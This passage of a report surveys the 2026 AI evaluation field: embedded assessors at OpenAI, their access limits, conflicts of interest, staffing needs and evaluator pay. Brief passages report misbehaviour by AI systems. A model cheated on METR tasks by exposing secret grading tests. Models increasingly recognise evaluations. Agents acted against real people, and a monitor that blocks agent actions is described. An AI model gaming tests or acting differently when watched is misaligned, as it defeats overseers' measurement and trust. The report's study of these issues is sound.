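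METR's first task at OpenAI is to look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that OpenAI's own tests missed. METR chooses its own priorities within that run. The two organisations have provisionally agreed on a second assessment, which would examine OpenAI's monitoring.

Goodfire, by contrast, will help monitor and debug training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it also plans to publish what it learns. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also relays a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, an idea Goodfire reportedly turned down. Goodfire's staff may greatly improve OpenAI's models, but they are closer to specialist contractors than to auditors.

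Transluce has published the fullest terms. For six weeks from early December, its staff can use a handful of OpenAI's models, including at least one internal model, and read the models' raw reasoning. They can also review selected alignment tests, a large number of transcripts and OpenAI's safety case documents. OpenAI must approve each team member beforehand and decides on any request for more access. Transluce will publicly list what it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how this affected its conclusions. If they disagree, Transluce can take the matter to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

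Beyond redaction, OpenAI bars Transluce from publishing results about internal-only models, so the public will read only about models that OpenAI has already released. This is odd, because the scheme grew out of an attack by models in internal testing. The committee will get the complete report and could act on a finding that is never made public.

Apollo can publish something it learned in conversation with an OpenAI employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI won't confirm a statement, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even when that information is the evidence for a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

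### Altman's promise

Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Von Arx thinks such conversations are valuable because employees tell evaluators what they are missing.

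Tomek Korbak called Altman's words an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI now wanted to walk back. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for the two organisations that investigated the Hugging Face attack, and was one of three safety employees the company had recently fired. His dismissal gives him a grievance, but he also knows better than most people what access those investigators needed.

OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It said assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list, and can get formal statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the assessors were getting "deep access", including to some of the researchers' most sensitive models and tools. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI presented the scheme as a way of keeping its commitments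 under the White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge.

The critics are right that the scheme falls short of Altman's pledge. Transluce states that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's, and Apollo had said that the terms did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation. In its reply, OpenAI defends the scheme as a beginning and doesn't claim that it delivers what Altman described. OpenAI may well be complying with the accord, which requires only an independent auditor.

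It is harder to judge whether the work will still be worth doing. Mowshowitz is glad that OpenAI voluntarily chose credible partners, and Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment early in 2027. But on 4 December EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that Apollo was accusing OpenAI of narrowing the project. Alexander Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI was treating the project as limited to "one part of one model's training". Researchers at Nightingale thought Apollo might be unable to reach a definite answer. If so, about a sixth of Apollo's staff will have worked for four months on a report that mostly describes what they could not determine.

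### Conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods

Evaluators who work alongside a company's staff are also good candidates for its jobs. Anthropic requires that they hold no shares in the company they evaluate and do not depend on it financially. OpenAI's protocols include conflict-of-interest disclosures and cooling-off periods, during which someone who has seen a company's secrets must not do certain other work. Charnock and colleagues recommend such periods mainly to protect the company, because an evaluator could otherwise take its methods to a competitor.

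A cooling-off period can protect the public too, if it also stops evaluators from taking a job with a company right after writing a report on it. Such a rule would make embedded work less attractive to people who might want to join an AI company later, including many who are qualified for the work.

The main attempt at a common standard is AEF-1, a set of minimum conditions from the AI Evaluator Forum. Transluce will use it to document its terms at OpenAI. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, finds serious gaps in the standard, writing that its check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending offers, and that an evaluation organisation's donors can have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. In his invented example, an evaluator receives a job offer at four times his salary from the company he is assessing, and worries that he will lose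 the job and any future invitation unless his report is glowing.

The gaps matter even if Bak-Coleman has not shown that anyone has behaved like this. People already move in both directions between safety organisations and AI companies. METR may well have stricter rules of its own. But because the field is so small, strict rules on past employment, friendships and donors would disqualify many of the people who can do the work.

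No conflict policy can resolve his objection about future access, because an evaluator needs the company's permission to come back. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists the organisation's assessments since March 2023. Those it did without a company's involvement were all of models from DeepSeek or Qwen, which anyone can download. METR needs an invitation to assess a closed model properly.

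### How many people the work would take

The six people from Apollo are about 17% of its roughly 35 staff, and a larger share of its evaluators. Six people working for four months is 24 person-months, about 35 times as much as METR's pilot in March.

METR has committed more, with six people at Anthropic out of the 25 to 27 technical staff it listed in late November, or nearly a quarter. That arrangement has no announced end. If the alignment assessment at OpenAI needed another six, almost half of METR's technical staff would be embedded at the two companies.

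Five of the companies whose leaders signed the accord build frontier models: Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Including Microsoft would make six. The table gives the number of full-time evaluators needed to cover them at three levels of effort. It assumes that a team of six is enough, because METR and Apollo both chose that number, and that each team works at one company at a time. It does not allow for holidays, illness, managers or the time needed to negotiate access.

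| Level of effort | One company | Five companies | Six companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| A team of six for four months each year | 2 | 10 | 12 |
| A team of six all year | 6 | 30 | 36 |
| A team of six all year for each of three subjects | 18 | 90 | 108 |

The first row looks manageable only if the visits follow one another through the year. If all six companies wanted assessors in the same four months, for example after a serious incident, they would need 36 people at once. If a cooling-off period made evaluators wait four months between companies, each team could make only half as many visits, and the companies would need 20 or 24 people instead of 10 or 12. Evaluators could do other work while they waited, but not the assessments the companies were asking for.

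Charnock and colleagues want assessments to run continuously, with a detailed public report at least every quarter. The second row is closer to this, and would require about as many people as METR or Apollo employs in total. They also want evaluators to cover at least the monitoring of AI agents inside the company, the security controls on those agents, and the alignment of the models. One team of six might manage all three at a basic level. The third row shows the staff needed if it could not, which is about the size of the UK AI Security Institute's whole technical team.

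Money is the smaller problem. At $350,000 per person, IFP's estimate for technical staff at CAISI, 36 evaluators would cost $12.6 million a year and 108 would cost less than $38 million. METR's salaries would raise these figures, but six of the richest companies in the industry could still afford them. However, METR refuses their money, so its donors would have to fund more of the supervision of companies far wealthier than they are. METR also says it already can't find enough suitable people.

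More organisations could share the work, as four are doing at OpenAI. Consultancies such as Accenture have far more employees than the specialist evaluators and could take on document reviews and compliance audits, leaving METR and Apollo to attack monitors and study training. AI agents could read more of the transcripts, although the investigators of the Hugging Face attack found that they could not always trust such agents. AI companies could also reduce the load by agreeing on standard contracts. Charnock and colleagues recommend this because evaluators and companies otherwise have to draft each agreement from scratch, which takes time from the few people who do the testing.

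## How job titles, skills and pay changed

Around the start of 2024, METR advertised for a research scientist to help choose its research questions and run the experiments, ideally someone who also knew about cybercrime and how to recruit a team. By 2026, METR and other employers had given much of that work to specialists, and both ends of METR's pay range for a technical post had risen by more than $125,000. Job titles matched the work only loosely, so the changes in the jobs are easier to show than the number of people doing them.

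### From a general research post to separate jobs

METR's undated research scientist advert is probably from December 2023 or soon after. METR took its current name that month, and it mentioned in the advert that OpenAI had recently promised a Risk-Informed Development Policy, a name OpenAI used only briefly in late 2023.

METR wanted a scientist to check that its evaluations measured risk accurately. The work included estimating how much more capable an agent might become through improvements made after its initial training, and how large a safety margin to leave for this. The only required qualification was a major role in at least one machine-learning research project. The list of bonus attributes was much longer and covered cybersecurity, fraud, complicated computer systems for running many agents, outside partnerships, and hiring and managing a small team.

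Most of these bonuses later became jobs, or large parts of jobs. Infrastructure was the first, since METR was looking for an engineering lead at about the same time. The lead would manage other engineers and a platform that could run a hundred agents at once, each in its own isolated virtual machine. They might also deal with AI companies and governments. METR thought the job would suit a "generalist who enjoys wearing many hats", perhaps a former founder.

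In June 2026, METR (2026) was advertising for a "Cloud Evals Infrastructure Engineer" with at least eight years' experience of cloud systems. The engineer would keep many thousands of containers (isolated packages of software) running at the same time. The job still included a few duties from earlier roles, such as managing staff accounts and answering colleagues' technical questions.

Running evaluations also became a separate job. In August 2026, a job board listed a METR position called *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution*. The role involved running models on tasks, checking the results carefully and writing them up for regulators, company documents and social media. It required software engineering, speed and attention to detail, while research judgement, the core of the earlier post, was only "nice to have".

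Misuse red-teaming became a separate job mainly at the AI companies. OpenAI paid for this work by the hour for GPT-4 but later advertised for a biosafety red-teaming specialist, and Anthropic's Safeguards team sought a red-team engineer in July 2026. Jobs securing the tests themselves came later. By that autumn, METR had advertised for a security engineer and a cyberforensics specialist, and the UK institute wanted technical staff for "agentic controls and forensics".

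Programme management is less clearly a separate job. The person running METR's evaluations has to keep several of them on schedule and coordinate with company contacts, regulators and METR's leaders. A larger organisation might give this work to a programme manager, but METR included it in the evaluator's job.

METR's job titles became broader as its work became more specialised. When it merged its research adverts in March 2026, "Member of Technical Staff, Research" replaced titles such as "Research Stream Lead". Recruits would join separate groups for capabilities, monitoring and alignment, which were more specialised than the research scientist's job had been. The broader title is practical for an organisation of about 35 people, because METR can consider one applicant for several groups and move staff when priorities change.

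### Why evaluators needed different skills

Evaluators needed harder tasks as models improved. In June 2026 METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. To find one by testing alone, it would have had to develop more hard tasks. A forum post from earlier that year, *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, argued that METR would soon need tasks that take people between 16 hours and five days, and asked whether it was having trouble hiring people to design them. Barnes's remarks that summer about a shortage of candidates make such trouble plausible, though she was talking about hiring for the whole team.

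Long tasks are expensive even before a model attempts them. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, another forum post, says many academics were shocked in 2024 that GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, cost $100,000. If two people each spent five eight-hour days on a task to provide a human comparison, at the $100 an hour that OpenAI paid most of its GPT-4 testers, the comparison would cost $8,000, compared with $1,600 for a one-day task. Comparisons for 38 five-day tasks would cost about $300,000, and good software engineers might charge more. An evaluation team therefore needs people who can decide which tasks are worth this expense and manage the contractors who attempt them.

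Evaluators also have to read what the model did. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the secret tests used to grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR warned that its measurement of the model's ability depended heavily on how METR detected and treated such attempts.

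The clues are in transcripts, the step-by-step records of an agent's actions, which can be very long when an agent has worked for hours. In its August advert, METR asks for someone who "can spot bugs in transcripts". The research scientist role in 2024 called for knowing where to look for bugs in machine-learning experiments. Both jobs require patience and suspicion, but an evaluator in 2026 must also recognise when the model caused the problem deliberately.

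An agent that works for longer also has more opportunities to do damage. One of METR's *Notes*, written by five authors in September 2026, describes a monitor that checks an agent's actions one at a time during an evaluation and can block them. The note sets out what would have to be true for the monitor to work, the evidence for each point and the remaining gaps. This work is security engineering as much as AI research. The UK institute had already learned how much such work mattered when agents in one of its routine tests acted against real people and organisations.

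Some assessments now involve little testing. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. It also drew on its own earlier research and ran a few tests over ten working days. An evaluator doing this work has to notice what is missing from a company's answers and ask for it, as an auditor would. Skill in negotiating over wording also helps, because Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text.

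### METR's pay from 2024 to 2026

METR's adverts are the best public evidence of how evaluators' pay has changed, because they cover both ends of the period and include salary ranges. The table shows base salaries, with midpoints rounded to the nearest thousand dollars.

| METR post | Date | Salary range | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research scientist | About 2024 | $158,000–$365,000 | $262,000 |
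| Engineering lead | About 2024 | $250,000–$400,000 | $325,000 |
| Technical staff, research | March 2026 | $250,000–$450,000 | $350,000 |
| Cloud infrastructure engineer | June 2026 | $286,000–$429,000 | $357,000 |
| Technical staff, evaluation execution | June and August 2026 | $286,000–$503,000 | $394,000 |

The March 2026 research post paid 58% more than the 2024 research post at the bottom of the range and 23% more at the top. The August evaluation post paid 81% more than the 2024 research post at the bottom, about 50% more at the midpoint and 38% more at the top. These percentages are not adjusted for inflation.

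METR's pay ranges probably exaggerate the rise in pay for any one kind of worker. In 2024 the top of the range was 2.3 times the bottom, wide enough for both a recent graduate and a veteran. By August the ratio was less than 1.8. METR may have raised the bottom of the range partly to attract more experienced people. The jobs also differed, since one was mostly research and the other mostly engineering.

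The infrastructure posts suggest a smaller increase. The bottom of the cloud engineer's pay range was 14% higher than the engineering lead's, and the top was 7% higher. But the lead managed other engineers, and the cloud engineer's advert doesn't mention managing anyone, so pay for the same responsibilities may have risen more than these figures suggest.

METR probably rewrote a March 2026 advert as the evaluation post on its job site in June, raising the pay range by 14% at the bottom and 12% at the top. The June post came from a listing created on 10 March, and both versions opened with the same note about merging METR's research adverts. OpenAI's pay range for cybersecurity researchers rose by 29% at the bottom and 12% at the top between February and November. The OpenAI figures are easier to compare because the job title stayed the same.

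On an older form still on its site in June, METR described its pay as competitive with Bay Area technology jobs, excluding equity, and listed few benefits beyond insurance and a mental health allowance. By November, it was comparing its base salaries with those of the top AI companies. It also matched employees' retirement contributions up to 8% of salary, offered 21 weeks of parental leave, and was willing to pay exceptional researchers much more than the advertised maximum.

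METR's $503,000 maximum is about 9% below the $555,000 OpenAI advertised for its head of preparedness. But OpenAI's figure excludes equity, which METR can't offer, so the gap in total pay was probably much larger.

The UK institute normally paid at most £145,000 (about $195,000), roughly $90,000 less than the minimum of METR's 2026 pay range for evaluators. That maximum would have been in the lower part of METR's 2024 pay range for research roles.

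### What job-market data count

LinkedIn's chief executive, Daniel Shapero, said that vacancies related to AI safety had risen by 91% in 12 months, according to *Компанії різко нарощують найм фахівців із безпеки ШІ*, an October 2026 article on the Ukrainian technology site InternetUA. This is strong evidence of growing demand for safety work in general, but weak evidence of demand for evaluators, because the category also includes policy analysts and compliance staff. The article's salary examples include an Anthropic analyst who enforces child safety rules, paid up to $285,000, and a Google strategist for child and family safety policy, paid up to $239,000 before bonus and shares. Neither would normally test a model for dangerous abilities. The article doesn't give the number of vacancies, so the 91% rise could mean a few hundred more or many thousands.

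The share of cybersecurity job adverts in the G7 countries asking for AI skills rose from 14.2% to 28.5% in a year, according to an AI Workforce Consortium report covered in SC Media's *AI skills in cybersecurity jobs double, but junior hiring lags* (2026). These figures are a poor guide to the number of AI red-teamers, since many of the adverts may be for people who would use AI to defend a network.

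When total adverts fall, the share asking for AI skills can also grow faster than the number that do. CyberSN's *Cybersecurity Jobs Report, 2026 through September* (2026) counted 235,786 US cybersecurity adverts in the first nine months of 2026, down 26.4% from 320,210 a year earlier. If the G7 shares applied to those totals, adverts asking for AI skills would have risen by 48%, from about 45,000 to 67,000, while their share roughly doubled. This is only an illustration, because the two reports cover different countries and periods.

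CyberSN, a staffing firm, sorts adverts by the work they describe because it considers job titles "noisy". The same approach would suit AI evaluation, where a keyword search can miss relevant jobs and count irrelevant ones. METR's August advert is for a job that mainly involves running evaluations, and its title doesn't include "red team". But the advert mentions "embedded redteaming" when describing METR's history. A full-text search might therefore count the post as a red-teaming job, unless it looked only for the usual spelling with a space or hyphen.

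Someone has to read job adverts to sort them by type of work, and two careful readers could disagree about mixed jobs, such as OpenAI roles that involve building both evaluations and safeguards.

Even if every advert were classified correctly, the total would measure adverts, not people hired. In June 2026, METR's job site had three entries: one for an infrastructure engineer, one for technical staff, and a general expression of interest, created in January 2023, that was not for any particular job. A program counting live adverts would have recorded three vacancies, and would have counted the expression of interest every month for over three years.

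### Whether AI will do the work itself

In 2026, METR tested whether public AI models could design new AI evaluations, one of evaluators' hardest tasks, and its researchers scored the designs. The test was part of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which assessed models on work relevant to speeding up AI research. The researchers did not consider any of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article.

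In the same test, METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. Newsroom America does not explain how a model could reach the bar without producing anything useful. Perhaps a competent design was enough to reach it, but METR's staff wanted one good enough to spend money on.

METR's researchers know what a good evaluation requires, but they were judging work that could replace their own. The best check would be to mix in designs by people and hide who wrote each one. Newsroom America does not mention such a comparison for this task, or how many designs the staff read. The number matters because finding no useful designs among 500 would be much stronger evidence than finding none among five. METR may also reject most first drafts by its own researchers. And a design that is no use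 to METR, which wants to learn something new about the best models, might be good enough for a company that needs a routine check before a product update.

Automation has gone further for tasks where success is easier to recognise. Anthropic and the UK and US institutes all run automated attacks on models, though people still choose the targets and define success.

METR has also automated some analysis. One of its November notes describes how AI "investigator agents" explored 19 alignment evaluations and 36 capability evaluations. They found that recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because a simulated setting looked fake or a task looked like a trap. In another project, METR used 5,305 transcripts of its technical staff working with a coding agent to estimate how much time the agent saved. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes that analysis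 as automated. Reading the transcripts by hand, at ten minutes each, would take one person almost 900 hours.

An automatic score can still be misleading. In March, METR found that software project maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written changes that had passed the automatic tests in a well-known coding benchmark. AI agents also gave unreliable help to investigators of the attack on Hugging Face. An agent saves little time if an evaluator has to recheck everything it reports, but unchecked errors may end up in a safety decision.

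Over the next few years, automation will probably reduce the labor needed for each attack or transcript more than it reduces the number of evaluators, because employers are asking for more tests and people still have to choose what to measure and decide whether to trust the results. But models went from clearly failing at evaluation design to being borderline at it in about a year, so people training to design evaluations can't count on the work remaining beyond what models can do. Matt Putz, a researcher at METR, expects trends on hard-to-score tasks to remain difficult to establish.

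### Is evaluation a job family?

A job family is a group of related roles with shared skills, recognised titles and a path from junior to senior posts. Evaluation roles do share skills, at least among engineers. METR, Apollo and Anthropic have all advertised for people who can build reliable software for testing AI agents, and Apollo and METR also want the results quickly. Someone who has done this work at one of them could probably do it at another with little retraining.

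The overlap is much smaller across the whole field. A biologist who assesses a model's instructions for recovering a virus and an engineer who keeps thousands of containers running may work on the same evaluation, but neither could do the other's job. The biologist's training and reputation come from biology. Such experts are better described as members of other professions who work on AI evaluations, sometimes for only a few days.

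Job titles are not yet stable. An engineer who runs evaluations could be a "Member of Technical Staff" at METR, an "Evals Engineer" at Apollo or a "Research Engineer" on Anthropic's Frontier Red Team. The US institute advertised for a scientist to design and run evaluations under the official title "IT Specialist (AI)". OpenAI kept the same title for its cybersecurity researchers from February to November 2026, but that title refers to the risk they study and doesn't mention testing models.

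The field has senior posts, but the steps leading up to them are harder to see from outside. In its March advert, METR distinguished researchers from a research group leader, who needed experience of hiring and developing researchers. Anthropic's red team has had the same head since it began, and the UK institute has heads of testing and red-teaming. But METR used one title for jobs paying from $286,000 to $503,000, so an evaluator there could be promoted, or paid much more, without a change of title.

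Getting a first job in the field may be the hardest step. METR has hired some people straight from university and from PhD programmes, but its cloud post required eight years' experience. In the cybersecurity market, SC Media reported that roles with senior titles grew by 65% and junior ones by only 5.9%. AI evaluation may not follow the same pattern, since its employers recruit from research as well as security. If it does, automation could make junior roles scarcer by taking over tasks that employers might otherwise give to beginners, such as checking transcripts and repeating known attacks.

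Evaluation is therefore close to being a job family for the engineers who build and run tests, but much less so for others in the field. Even among these engineers, someone who left METR after three years might be well qualified to work at the UK institute, but the institute could not tell from the title "Member of Technical Staff" whether to appoint that person to a junior or senior post.
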